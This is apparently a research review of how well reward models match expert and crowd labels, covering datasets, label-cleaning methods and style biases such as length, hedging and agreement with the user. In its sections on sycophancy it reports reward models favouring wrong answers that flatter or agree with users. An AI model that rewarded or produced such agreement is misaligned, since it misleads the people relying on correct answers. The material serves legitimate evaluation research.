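Training on the original legal pairs hardly helped, and general pairs helped more. The largest gain came from rewriting the legal pairs so that both answers had a similar length. A refusal is usually a sentence long and an unsupported answer may run to several paragraphs, so a model can learn the typical length of the preferred answer without learning anything about evidence. Summing the log-probabilities of words makes this worse. If each word contributes about −0.5, a 20-word refusal scores −10 and a 200-word answer scores −100.

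The table compares general language models with the same models after training. A separate test, ContextualJudgeBench, includes general-purpose reward models and covers answers based on documents in many subjects. Before further training, the 14 language models and several dedicated reward models and judges it tested, including Skywork-Reward, mostly did only slightly better than chance.

Two American tests have questions with known answers, so scoring them doesn't require LLM judges. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the Ministral model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% after training. Before training, it had answered "yes" almost every time. On bar exam questions, its accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, which is within the margin of error. The housing questions mostly require reading a statute correctly, while the bar exam questions require weighing competing legal arguments,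 so the training seems to have taught the model more about using documents than about law.

### Long research reports

Labels for reports that take a chatbot many web searches to write come from both LLMs and people. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected reports on AI research, finance, technology and other subjects. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, had scored the reports against rubrics written for each task. The researchers grouped reports on the same question into sets of two, three or four, with one labelled best. They kept only sets whose reports differed in length by no more than about 10%, so that a preference for long answers would not help a reward model.

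People with doctorates, or studying for one, checked the sets and removed those where they completely disagreed with the LLM scores. They saw only sets with consistent LLM scores, and they could remove labels but not replace them. The labels in the remaining 331 sets are therefore ones that experts could accept but might not have chosen independently.

The table shows how often some of the leading models picked the best report.

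| Model | Type | Two reports | Three reports | Four reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2 | LLM judge | 87.5% | 79.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 81.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 68.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |

The LLM judges are clearly better on pairs. The last model in the table, a 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained for *RewardBench 2*, still falls well short of them, so size alone doesn't close the gap. With more reports to compare, however, GPT-4.1 drops below both reward models. A reward model scores each report separately, while an LLM judge reads them all together and may lose track when there are several long ones. The last column is imprecise because there are only 33 sets of four.

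Some of the LLM judges' lead may come from standards they share with the models used in labelling. Gemini 2.5 Flash is from the same family as one of the models that made the labels, and Kimi K2 is from the same family as a model that helped to filter them. Shared standards can't explain the whole lead, because two large Qwen models that had no part in the labelling also scored about 81% on pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges generalise better, while most reward models were trained on ordinary conversations and not on this kind of report.

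### Lay votes on specialist answers

None of these six studies collected lay votes on the answers its experts or LLM judges labelled, so they can't show whether a reward model would agree with laypeople or experts when the two differ. MultiPref has votes from both groups, but its experts were crowd workers screened by education, and most of its prompts are general.

MOOVE would be well suited to the missing test of how often reward models agree with clinicians when crowd raters do not. In about 3,260 of its comparisons, the clinician gave the two answers different accuracy ratings, which could serve as gold labels. Researchers could ask crowd raters to vote on 1,000 of these pairs and run existing reward models on the same pairs. If the crowd disagreed with the clinicians on a fifth of them, those 200 pairs would be enough to estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often a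 reward model's choice matches the clinicians' in such cases.

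## Whether better labels in training close the gap

If reward models miss errors because their raters missed them, a reward model trained on better labels should pick the correct answer more often on the same test. To check this, researchers need to change only the labels, because a larger dataset, a stronger starting model or a different mix of questions can also raise scores. Most published datasets differ in several of these ways at once.

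MultiPref allows a clean comparison because experts and crowd raters labelled the same pairs. A researcher could train one language model twice, once on each group's labels, and test both versions on answers graded by a program. The difference would probably be small, because random errors do reward models little harm and most labels would be the same in both runs, since the two groups rarely chose opposite winners when each was unanimous. The two versions would score very differently only if the experts' labels differed from the crowd's in a consistent way, such as by favouring shorter answers.

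Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), who created MultiPref, tested mixtures of human and language model labels in *Hybrid Preferences*. Each pair had both kinds of label, so they could train reward models on many mixtures without changing the pairs. They then trained another model to predict which mixture would work best and used it to decide which pairs to send to people. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored higher on RewardBench than models trained on either source alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised safety concerns or were moderately complex. This is good evidence that the source of the labels matters, but the experiment compared people with a language model, so the gain can't be credited to expertise.

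### Hiring specialists

Nvidia hired specialist raters on a much larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers, divided into general questions, science and mathematics, code, and 13 languages other than English. Science raters needed a degree in a relevant subject, code raters needed work experience in software engineering, and language raters had to be fluent. The requirements for general raters were lower. All raters could search the web but not consult a language model. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from much preferring one answer to much preferring the other.

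The specialists agreed with one another about as much as the general raters did. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code, 0.857 for languages and 0.896 for general questions.

These figures are so high partly because of filtering. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. If five raters chose between two answers at random, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's finer scale weakens this effect, but its kappas still can't be compared with those from unfiltered votes.

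Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often each one picked the correct answer on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. HelpSteer2 is Nvidia's earlier dataset, which had no specialist groups.

| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
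| General | 18,638 | 79.8% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | 4,918 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| Languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 84.5% | 69.3% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 40,476 | 82.7% | 66.1% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | 74.1% | 63.7% | 68.6% |

Training on the science pairs produced the same mathematics score as training on the general pairs, with about a quarter as many pairs, and a better code score. Removing the science pairs from the full dataset lowered the mathematics score from 82.7% to 75.8%, although they were only 12% of the data. The gain could come from the questions as easily as from the raters' degrees, because the science pairs contain science questions and no general raters labelled the same pairs.

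The code specialists' labels did worse than the science specialists' on RM-Bench's code questions, and they added nothing on that test when combined with the other three parts. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because they had asked code raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the code problems in both benchmarks test only correctness. Consistent with this, the model trained only on code labels scored 94.0%, the highest of any model, on the RM-Bench items where the correct answer also had the more elaborate style, but 52.2% on the items where the wrong answer did. The raters may have applied their expertise as Nvidia wanted, but to different criteria from the benchmark's.

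The reward model least influenced by length was trained on labels from raters chosen only for fluency. It picked the correct answer 84.7% of the time when both answers were short and 78.3% when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on the general, science and code parts, the figures were 84.6% and 59.8%. The language pairs came from a different contractor, had shorter answers and used older, probably easier prompts, any of which could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues held only the base model constant across the table.

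The language-trained model's resistance to favoring longer answers didn't make it better for training a chatbot, at least with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The chatbot trained with it scored an average of 8.81 out of 10, and the one trained with the English model scored 9.24. LLM judges may also favor longer answers, so these scores don't show which chatbot was more often correct.

### Crowd votes and specialist labels under one recipe

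In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. Their results let us compare HelpSteer3 with votes from Arena's visitors. The first two columns of scores come from PPE.

| Training data | Matches crowd votes | Picks the correct answer | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 55,000 votes | 67.1% | 64.0% | 55.6% |
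| Arena, 100,000 votes | 69.4% | 60.3% | 58.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5% | 55.9% | 66.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5% | 59.6% | 70.4% |
| All datasets combined | 65.5% | 63.3% | 70.2% |

Training on Arena votes gives the best predictions of other Arena votes. On checked answers, it also does at least as well as training on HelpSteer3, so HelpSteer3's specialist labels don't bring the reward model closer to the gold labels on this test. On RM-Bench, however, training on HelpSteer3 leads by at least 12 points.

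The tests probably disagree because misleading style is common in RM-Bench and rarer in PPE's checked pairs. HelpSteer3's labels seem to have made the reward model rely less on style, without making it better at telling right from wrong when two responses look alike. The raters' training, the filtering and the choice of prompts could all have contributed, and the datasets also differ in size.

None of the 39 datasets produced a score above 64.4% on the checked answers, whether people or language models had labelled it. Combining them all gave 63.3%, so adding more labels of the usual kind didn't help.

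### Cleaning the helpful-and-harmless data

Researchers can look for mistakes in old labels instead of collecting new ones. Much of this work uses a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, in which crowd raters chose between chatbot replies. Some raters judged which reply was more helpful, and others judged which was less harmful.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) relabelled this data with GPT-4. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 four times which reply was better, ignoring the original label. They kept the pair if at least three of the four verdicts matched and discarded it as vague if the verdicts split evenly. They also removed pairs with identical or empty replies and pairs in which the preferred reply was toxic.

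They then tested ten reward models on the relabelled test sets. Several scored near or below 50%, and the best, Starling-34B, scored between 74% and 80%. But GPT-4 labelled Starling's training data, a dataset called Nectar, so Starling's lead may come partly from sharing GPT-4's preferences. The researchers also compared two reward models' scores with human ratings, and Starling-34B's scores matched the ratings much better than those of the weaker model, GPT-J. GPT-4's labels therefore carry some information about what people think, but we can't tell from the relabelled data how often the original raters were wrong.

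In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench to judge the original labels. They called these models "gold" and counted how many agreed with each label.

| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
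| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows make up 25.8% of the data, which Yeh and colleagues describe as showing "a high degree of unreliability". To find out why, they had three people relabel 40 pairs from each row, and also let them mark both replies as good or both as bad. The more reward models agreed with the original label, the more often these annotators did too.

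When all eight reward models and most of the annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases were clear mistakes by the original rater. In one, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The rater preferred a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Many of the other disputed pairs had no right label, because both replies were bad, especially among the harmless pairs, or because the choice depended on taste. The 25.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and the check covered only 160 pairs.

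Yeh and colleagues cleaned the data by flipping the labels that all eight reward models had rejected and removing the harmless pairs whose labels only one to three models had agreed with. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cleaned data and another on the original, and GPT-4o compared their replies to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. Because this figure includes ties, two identical models would also score above 50% if some comparisons were tied.

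They also report that accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. However, the 72% was measured on the original test labels, and the 83% appears to have been measured on the cleaned ones. Removing disputed pairs and flipping labels makes a test easier for any model whose preferences match the committee's, so the two figures aren't comparable.

### Reward models as judges of human labels

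Using reward models to decide which human labels are wrong is circular if a similar model scores the result. Suppose a committee of reward models rejects the crowd's label on 70 of 1,000 pairs. On 45 of them the rater clicked the wrong button, and on the other 25 the rater correctly chose a short answer over a longer, false one. Flipping all 70 labels corrects 45 and makes 25 wrong, but a judge model that also favours long answers would count all 70 as improvements.

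The committee also can't detect mistakes that it shares with the crowd. If the raters chose a confident false answer and all eight reward models also score it higher, the pair looks completely reliable. This kind of cleaning is best at removing label noise, the less harmful kind of error. It leaves much of the systematic rater bias in place and may add some of the committee's own bias.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with such corrections. When two earlier Skywork reward models decided which labels to flip, people agreed with 57% of one model's flips and 61% of the other's, little better than chance. They agreed with 92% of the flips when the deciding models were trained on Skywork's new data, including one trained only on labels that people had verified. A reward model can therefore help check labels if it was trained on more careful labels than the ones it checks.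 The 92% may be somewhat too high, because the people checking the flips probably followed similar standards to those who labelled the training data. Yeh and colleagues also required all eight reward models to agree before flipping a label, which should make their flips more reliable than a single model's.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, always training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way. They scored the resulting chatbots with a reward model not used in training. Removing every pair whose label was rejected by a majority of a six-model committee gave the best average score on all four datasets.

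Flipping the same labels instead raised the score from 6.0 to 7.0 on Anthropic's data, but lowered it from 6.5 to 5.5 on HelpSteer2 and from 6.3 to 3.2 on a safety dataset. Many of the rejected labels were probably correct or belonged to pairs with no clear winner, so flipping them would have taught the chatbot something false. If the labels had simply been wrong, flipping them should have helped on all three datasets.

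One method ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts that each covered the most topics. The chatbots trained on them had the highest rate of wins and ties on two of the four datasets, including Anthropic's. A better chatbot after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the cleaning found wrong labels. Removing pairs also changes which prompts remain and how many, and this comparison can't separate those effects from the effect of correcting mistakes.

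### Raters with search engines and written guidance

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which scored among the best in earlier sections, were trained on a mix of human and machine labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, labelled pairs following a written protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other questions but made the final decision themselves. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. They labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000 labels.

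Language models labelled a much larger set, using up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. They then collected more pairs like those it had got wrong and repeated the process eight times, ending with about a million pairs.

The second stage was automated. Reward models from the first stage checked the labels on tens of millions of other pairs, and language models relabelled some of the pairs on which the checks disagreed.

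In the first round of this process, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3. After all eight rounds, the model scored 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did almost nothing to improve the score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

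Another experiment changed only how people labelled. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained the same starting model on each set of labels.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
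| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

Before relabelling, the three sets had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the first gain could be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is less likely to be. The same people did the labelling throughout, so the gain came from guidance, tools and probably time. They weren't subject specialists. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that they didn't pay for expert labelling and that annotators may not be experts in every kind of mathematics or code. This supports the suggestion from Hosking and colleagues' work on confident text that ordinary raters could catch many more errors with better working conditions.

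The benchmark average combines correctness and agreement with raters, so it doesn't show which one the better labels improved. The finished models improved on both. An earlier Skywork model, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained on roughly 80,000 pairs, matched 62.2% of PPE's crowd votes and picked the correct answer 62.5% of the time. The new model matched 77.3% of the votes and picked the correct answer 83.4% of the time.

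A program checked PPE's answers, so the correctness gain doesn't depend on one model's judgment of another. The gain could still be inflated if test questions leaked into the training data, although the researchers removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with any test prompt. The comparison also changes the amount of data along with its quality, so the smaller experiments are better evidence for the value of careful labels. The final scores show the combined effect of careful labels and scale.

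### Pairs on which raters agree

Choosing which pairs to train on is another way to improve labels. A pair on which all 22 raters chose the same answer has a more reliable label than one that split them 11 to 11. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether reliable labels make a better reward model in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts.

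In one experiment, the same 13-billion-parameter model was trained separately on four sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range of agreement, and one was a random sample. The pool of raters was also the same for every set, so this is one of the better-controlled experiments on training labels. It still doesn't isolate label quality, because the two summaries also tend to differ more in pairs on which raters agree.

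Training on the balanced set gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 held-out pairs, and training on the lowest-agreement set gave the lowest. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries on four criteria. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
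|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Reward models clearly did worse when trained on pairs that divided raters. The label on an evenly divided pair is nearly random, so a model can learn little from it. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that training on pairs with a range of agreement is better than using only those with the most agreement, because the easy pairs may teach only superficial signs of quality.

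The results are reversed for factual consistency, which matters most for the gap between crowd and gold labels. The highest-agreement set matched the experts best (0.75), and the balanced set did much worse (0.35). This may be chance, because the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement as the balanced set but scored 0.69. If two such similar training sets can differ by 0.34, the experiment can show that coin-toss labels are harmful, but not which of the other three sets brings a reward model closest to the experts.

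## What the gap shows about what a reward model has learned

Better labels can bring a reward model closer to a gold standard, as some of the retraining experiments found, but poor labels are only one possible cause of a low gold score. A common argument skips the other causes:

1. Crowd raters sometimes prefer wrong answers.
2. A reward model trained on their choices agrees with them more often than with gold labels.
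3. So the reward model has learned to predict approval rather than correctness.

The evidence for the two premises is mixed, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both were always true.

### When crowd raters prefer wrong answers

Crowd raters prefer some wrong answers, but how often depends on who they are and what a study asks them to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared how much raters favored agreeable answers in three datasets. A language model scored each answer from 0, for strongly challenging the user's claim, to 6, for explicitly endorsing it. The margin was the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. It was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

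The datasets differed more on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, where agreeing with the user is a mistake. The margin on these claims was 23.4 points in Arena votes, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Part of Arena's margin may reflect a preference for politeness, because a gentle correction scores as more agreeable than a blunt one.

A reward model can learn a mistake from wrong labels only if those labels also form a pattern. This could happen if, for example, most labels were wrong on pairs where the user states a mistaken belief.

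### Scores from different pairs

Many reward models agree with gold labels at least as often as with the crowd. Of the nine with both pairwise scores in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, five did better on checked answers than on crowd votes, though one of them by less than a point. The two scores come from different prompts, so comparing them gives only weak evidence in either direction.

The choice of prompts can affect a reward model's score more than the choice of standard. Li and colleagues found that Arena's own reward model picked the answer voters preferred on 87.5% of mathematics prompts, 73.9% of coding prompts and 71.5% of prompts about other knowledge. Votes on mathematics may be easier to predict because most voters choose the correct answer when only one is correct. The same model would therefore score higher against the crowd on a benchmark with more mathematics.

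Measured agreement with gold labels also depends on how researchers select pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) paired correct and incorrect solutions to problems from GSM8K, a test set of school mathematics. The reward model's scores for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher. This suited a study of one way to learn from preferences, but on those pairs the reward model agrees with the gold label every time, whatever its real error rate.

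When a study uses the same pairs for both scores, a lower score against gold means that the reward model matches the crowd label on most pairs where the gold and crowd labels differ, but the scores don't show why.

### Approval and correctness usually favour the same answer

People mostly approve of answers they believe are correct. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) cites an earlier finding that a rater's judgment of an answer's correctness matches the same rater's judgment of its overall quality almost perfectly. A model that predicts approval and a model that predicts correctness will therefore pick the same answer on most pairs, and only pairs where the approved answer is not the correct one can distinguish them.

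A reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices also doesn't show which features it uses to predict them. Sharma and colleagues fitted a simple regression to their 23 features of each pair. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used the same Anthropic dataset and added four measured features: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. This raised their best model's AUC to 0.84, compared with less than 0.74 for text alone. Surface features clearly help to predict these labels, but a model with the same accuracy may rely on different ones.

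Some reward models also predict approval badly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness, one feature at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On the pairs with added jargon or vagueness, four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

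Those reward models favoured features that people slightly disliked, which is not what one expects of a model that has learned only approval. However, the judges were not the people who had labelled the training data, and 100 pairs is a small sample. The researchers looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer used a list, labellers preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

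A slight preference in the labels can look like a strong one when a reward model is tested on answers rewritten to differ in only one trait. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference for jargon gives the answer with jargon a score lead of ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18. In ordinary pairs, other differences usually outweigh this lead. When two answers differ only in jargon, the lead decides every comparison, so counting wins will show a strong preference.

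Differences between reward models are another sign that the models learn more than approval. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how several of them ranked the same items and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.55. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two of these models disagreed on about 22% of pairs on average. Different training data may explain some of this, but the paper concludes that reward models with similar training objectives aren't interchangeable.

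### Four explanations of a low gold score

A reward model may disagree with gold labels because of random label noise, a learned bias toward some style, an inability to tell right from wrong on hard material, or a difference between what the raters and the experts were judging. The table lists the pattern each cause predicts and an observation that would distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Where the errors fall | On split pairs, the reward model | Distinguishing observation |
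|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Anywhere, but mostly where the answers are close in quality | Usually sides with gold | New votes from similar raters reverse many of the wrong labels |
| Learned bias | Where the wrong answer has the favoured style | Usually sides with the crowd | The errors disappear when both answers have the same style |
| Inability | On hard questions | Sides with each about equally, unless style tips the balance | The score falls with difficulty and rises with a larger base model trained on the same labels |
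| A different question | Where raters weigh something that the gold standard leaves out | Usually sides with the crowd | The same raters choose the gold answer when asked the gold standard's question |

Random rater errors are probably most common when two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who choose the better answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in quality and β is how careful the raters are. With β at 1, a rater is right 62% of the time when the answers differ by 0.5 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. The better answer still gets most of the votes however small the difference, so a reward model with enough data learns the right order.

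If noise alone explained the gap, the reward model would agree with the gold label on split pairs about as often as it picks the right answer elsewhere, because those pairs would be split only by one mistaken vote. Reward models tolerated many random errors when Shen and colleagues flipped their labels, so noise alone is unlikely to cause a large gap unless the training set is small.

If the gap comes from inability, reward models should do worse as questions get harder. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compared reward models' scores for generated GSM8K solutions with their scores for the reference solutions. The best reward model, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, scored a wrong solution above the reference in 3.11% of cases. If those cases include correct solutions, the error rate on wrong ones is higher. The reward models in Frick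 and colleagues' benchmark did little better than chance on GPQA's much harder questions. The models and methods differ, but the contrast is large.

Difficulty alone can't show whether a reward model's errors come from inability or bias, because style influences the model most when it can't judge the content. Training a larger base model on the same labels is a better test. If the gold score rises, the labels were not the only obstacle. In Frick and colleagues' results, the AUC of InternLM's three reward models on checked answers rises with size, but their agreement with crowd votes rises from the smallest to the middle model and then falls slightly. If the developers trained all three on the same pairs, the last increase in size improved the model's judgment of correctness but not its prediction of votes.

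The last possibility is that the raters and the experts who gave the gold labels were answering different questions. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements between raters to taste or to different readings of the prompt. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT put helpfulness first for training labels and truthfulness first for the final evaluation. A researcher could test this possibility by having the same people judge the same pairs under both instructions. If their choice on a pair changes, the difference comes from the question they were asked, but if they still choose the false answer when told to put truthfulness first, they have made a mistake.

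### Changing the style and keeping the answer

Researchers test for a learned bias by rewriting an answer so that its style changes but its correctness doesn't. *DynaCF* (2026) proposes keeping the rejected answer fixed, rewriting the chosen one in a plainer style (formatting, length or tone), and recording how far the margin between their scores moves and whether the winner changes. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.6. If removing the bullet points lowers the chosen answer's score to 1.4, the margin goes from 0.5 to −0.2, so the formatting had decided the comparison.

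Rewriting an answer to test a reward model can mislead, because a language model asked to change one thing often changes others. *RATE* (2024) gives an example in which an answer with typing errors scored −7.6. After a language model rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, it scored −5.6, which made the initial vowel seem to lower the score. But the rewrite had also fixed the typing errors, and when the language model rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The method therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Results from this method suggest that much of the "length bias" that researchers attribute to reward models may be an artefact of simpler comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same method and found a modest 60.1% preference for wordier answers, against 89.5% for answers with added structure.

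*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of answers to questions with known solutions, which is close to testing split pairs with style held equal. For each GSM8K problem, it compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and with a wordy version of the correct one of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or wordy.

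An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that was the wordier one. A benchmark with long correct answers would have given it a good gold score for favouring length. Several newer reward models penalised wordiness, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Predicting what the crowd approves wouldn't produce errors of this kind.

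Fein and colleagues also added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average across five reward models, because the models often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. All five also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one.

Their test of agreement with the user comes closest to separating bias from inability. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user gave no opinion, then had the user suggest an answer.

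| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Each model was tested only on questions it had got right without a suggestion, and a wrong suggestion made even the best model miss almost a quarter of them. Lack of ability can't easily explain these errors in the stronger models, but it may explain DeBERTa's result. A model that often guesses will get some questions right by luck, and those questions pass the filter. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 60% even when the user suggested the correct answer, so its original successes were probably not reliable.

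A reward model that follows a wrong suggestion might be rewarding flattery, or it might be treating the suggestion as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested both explanations on chatbots. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the chatbots chose the outside source's answer more often, which we wouldn't expect if they were flattering the user. The experiment didn't include reward models, but a similar test on them would be easy to run by attributing the wrong suggestion to a reference book instead of the user.

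Changing style and correctness separately, and then together, lets researchers compare their effects on a reward model's score. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) does this with 100 correct responses in each of four domains, including mathematics and code. A fixed rule makes each response wrong with the smallest possible edit, such as changing the final number or replacing an equals test with a not-equals test. Adding a comment-like prefix changes the style. If a correct response scores 3.0 without the prefix and 2.6 with it, and the wrong version scores 1.0 without it and 0.9 with it, the effect of correctness is the average of 2.0 and 1.7, or 1.85. The effect of style is the average of 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.25.

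In that study, the error lowered the reward more than the prefix did in every domain, and the correct version won between 91.5% and 100% of comparisons. The edits may be easy to spot, though, because a changed final number contradicts the working above it, and a model could detect that mismatch without being able to solve the problem. The reward came from a Turing-test game rather than crowd preferences, but the design would work equally well on a reward model trained on votes.

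*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that fits a particular user's requirements. The models' choices were robust to paraphrasing, and the researchers concluded that the models were responding to meaning rather than surface wording. But a paraphrase can keep an answer's length and confident tone, so the models could still have the biases that Fein and colleagues found.

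### Looking inside reward models

Researchers can also look for a bias in a reward model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading an answer. Fein and colleagues ran hedged and direct versions of the same answers through each reward model and recorded the activations just before the scoring layer. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of every answer's activations along this direction and computed the score from what was left.

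This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. Afterwards, each one preferred the direct wording on questions it had originally ranked correctly and the hedged wording on those it had got wrong. So the activations still held some information about how reliable each judgment was, which the preference for confident wording had masked.

Removing the biases hardly changed agreement with gold labels. The models' average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was 70.1% before either removal, 70.1% after removing the hedging direction and 69.3% after removing the length direction. When the models chose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, removing the length direction raised the share of correct picks only from 62.1% to 62.8%. If length and hedging had caused most of the errors on these tests, the scores should have risen much more.

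Style may also have raised reward models' gold scores on *RewardBench 2*. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface features that predict which answer a benchmark labels as the winner. In the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, every answer with one kind of apologetic refusal was a winner. In the part with several equally good answers, length changed the odds of winning by a factor of two. In the instruction-following part, none of 95 candidate features predicted the label. Removing a bias from a reward model could therefore lower its score in one part and raise it in another.

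Agreement with the user was harder to remove. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for it, the reward models also became less likely to agree with users who were right. They conclude that user agreement overlaps with useful signals in these models. One would expect this result if raters reward agreement mostly when the user has a point, as the Meta analysis of preference data suggests.

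Other studies break activations down into many narrower features with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that describes each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of readable features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses these features to detect when a change that preserves an answer's meaning has reversed a reward model's choice.

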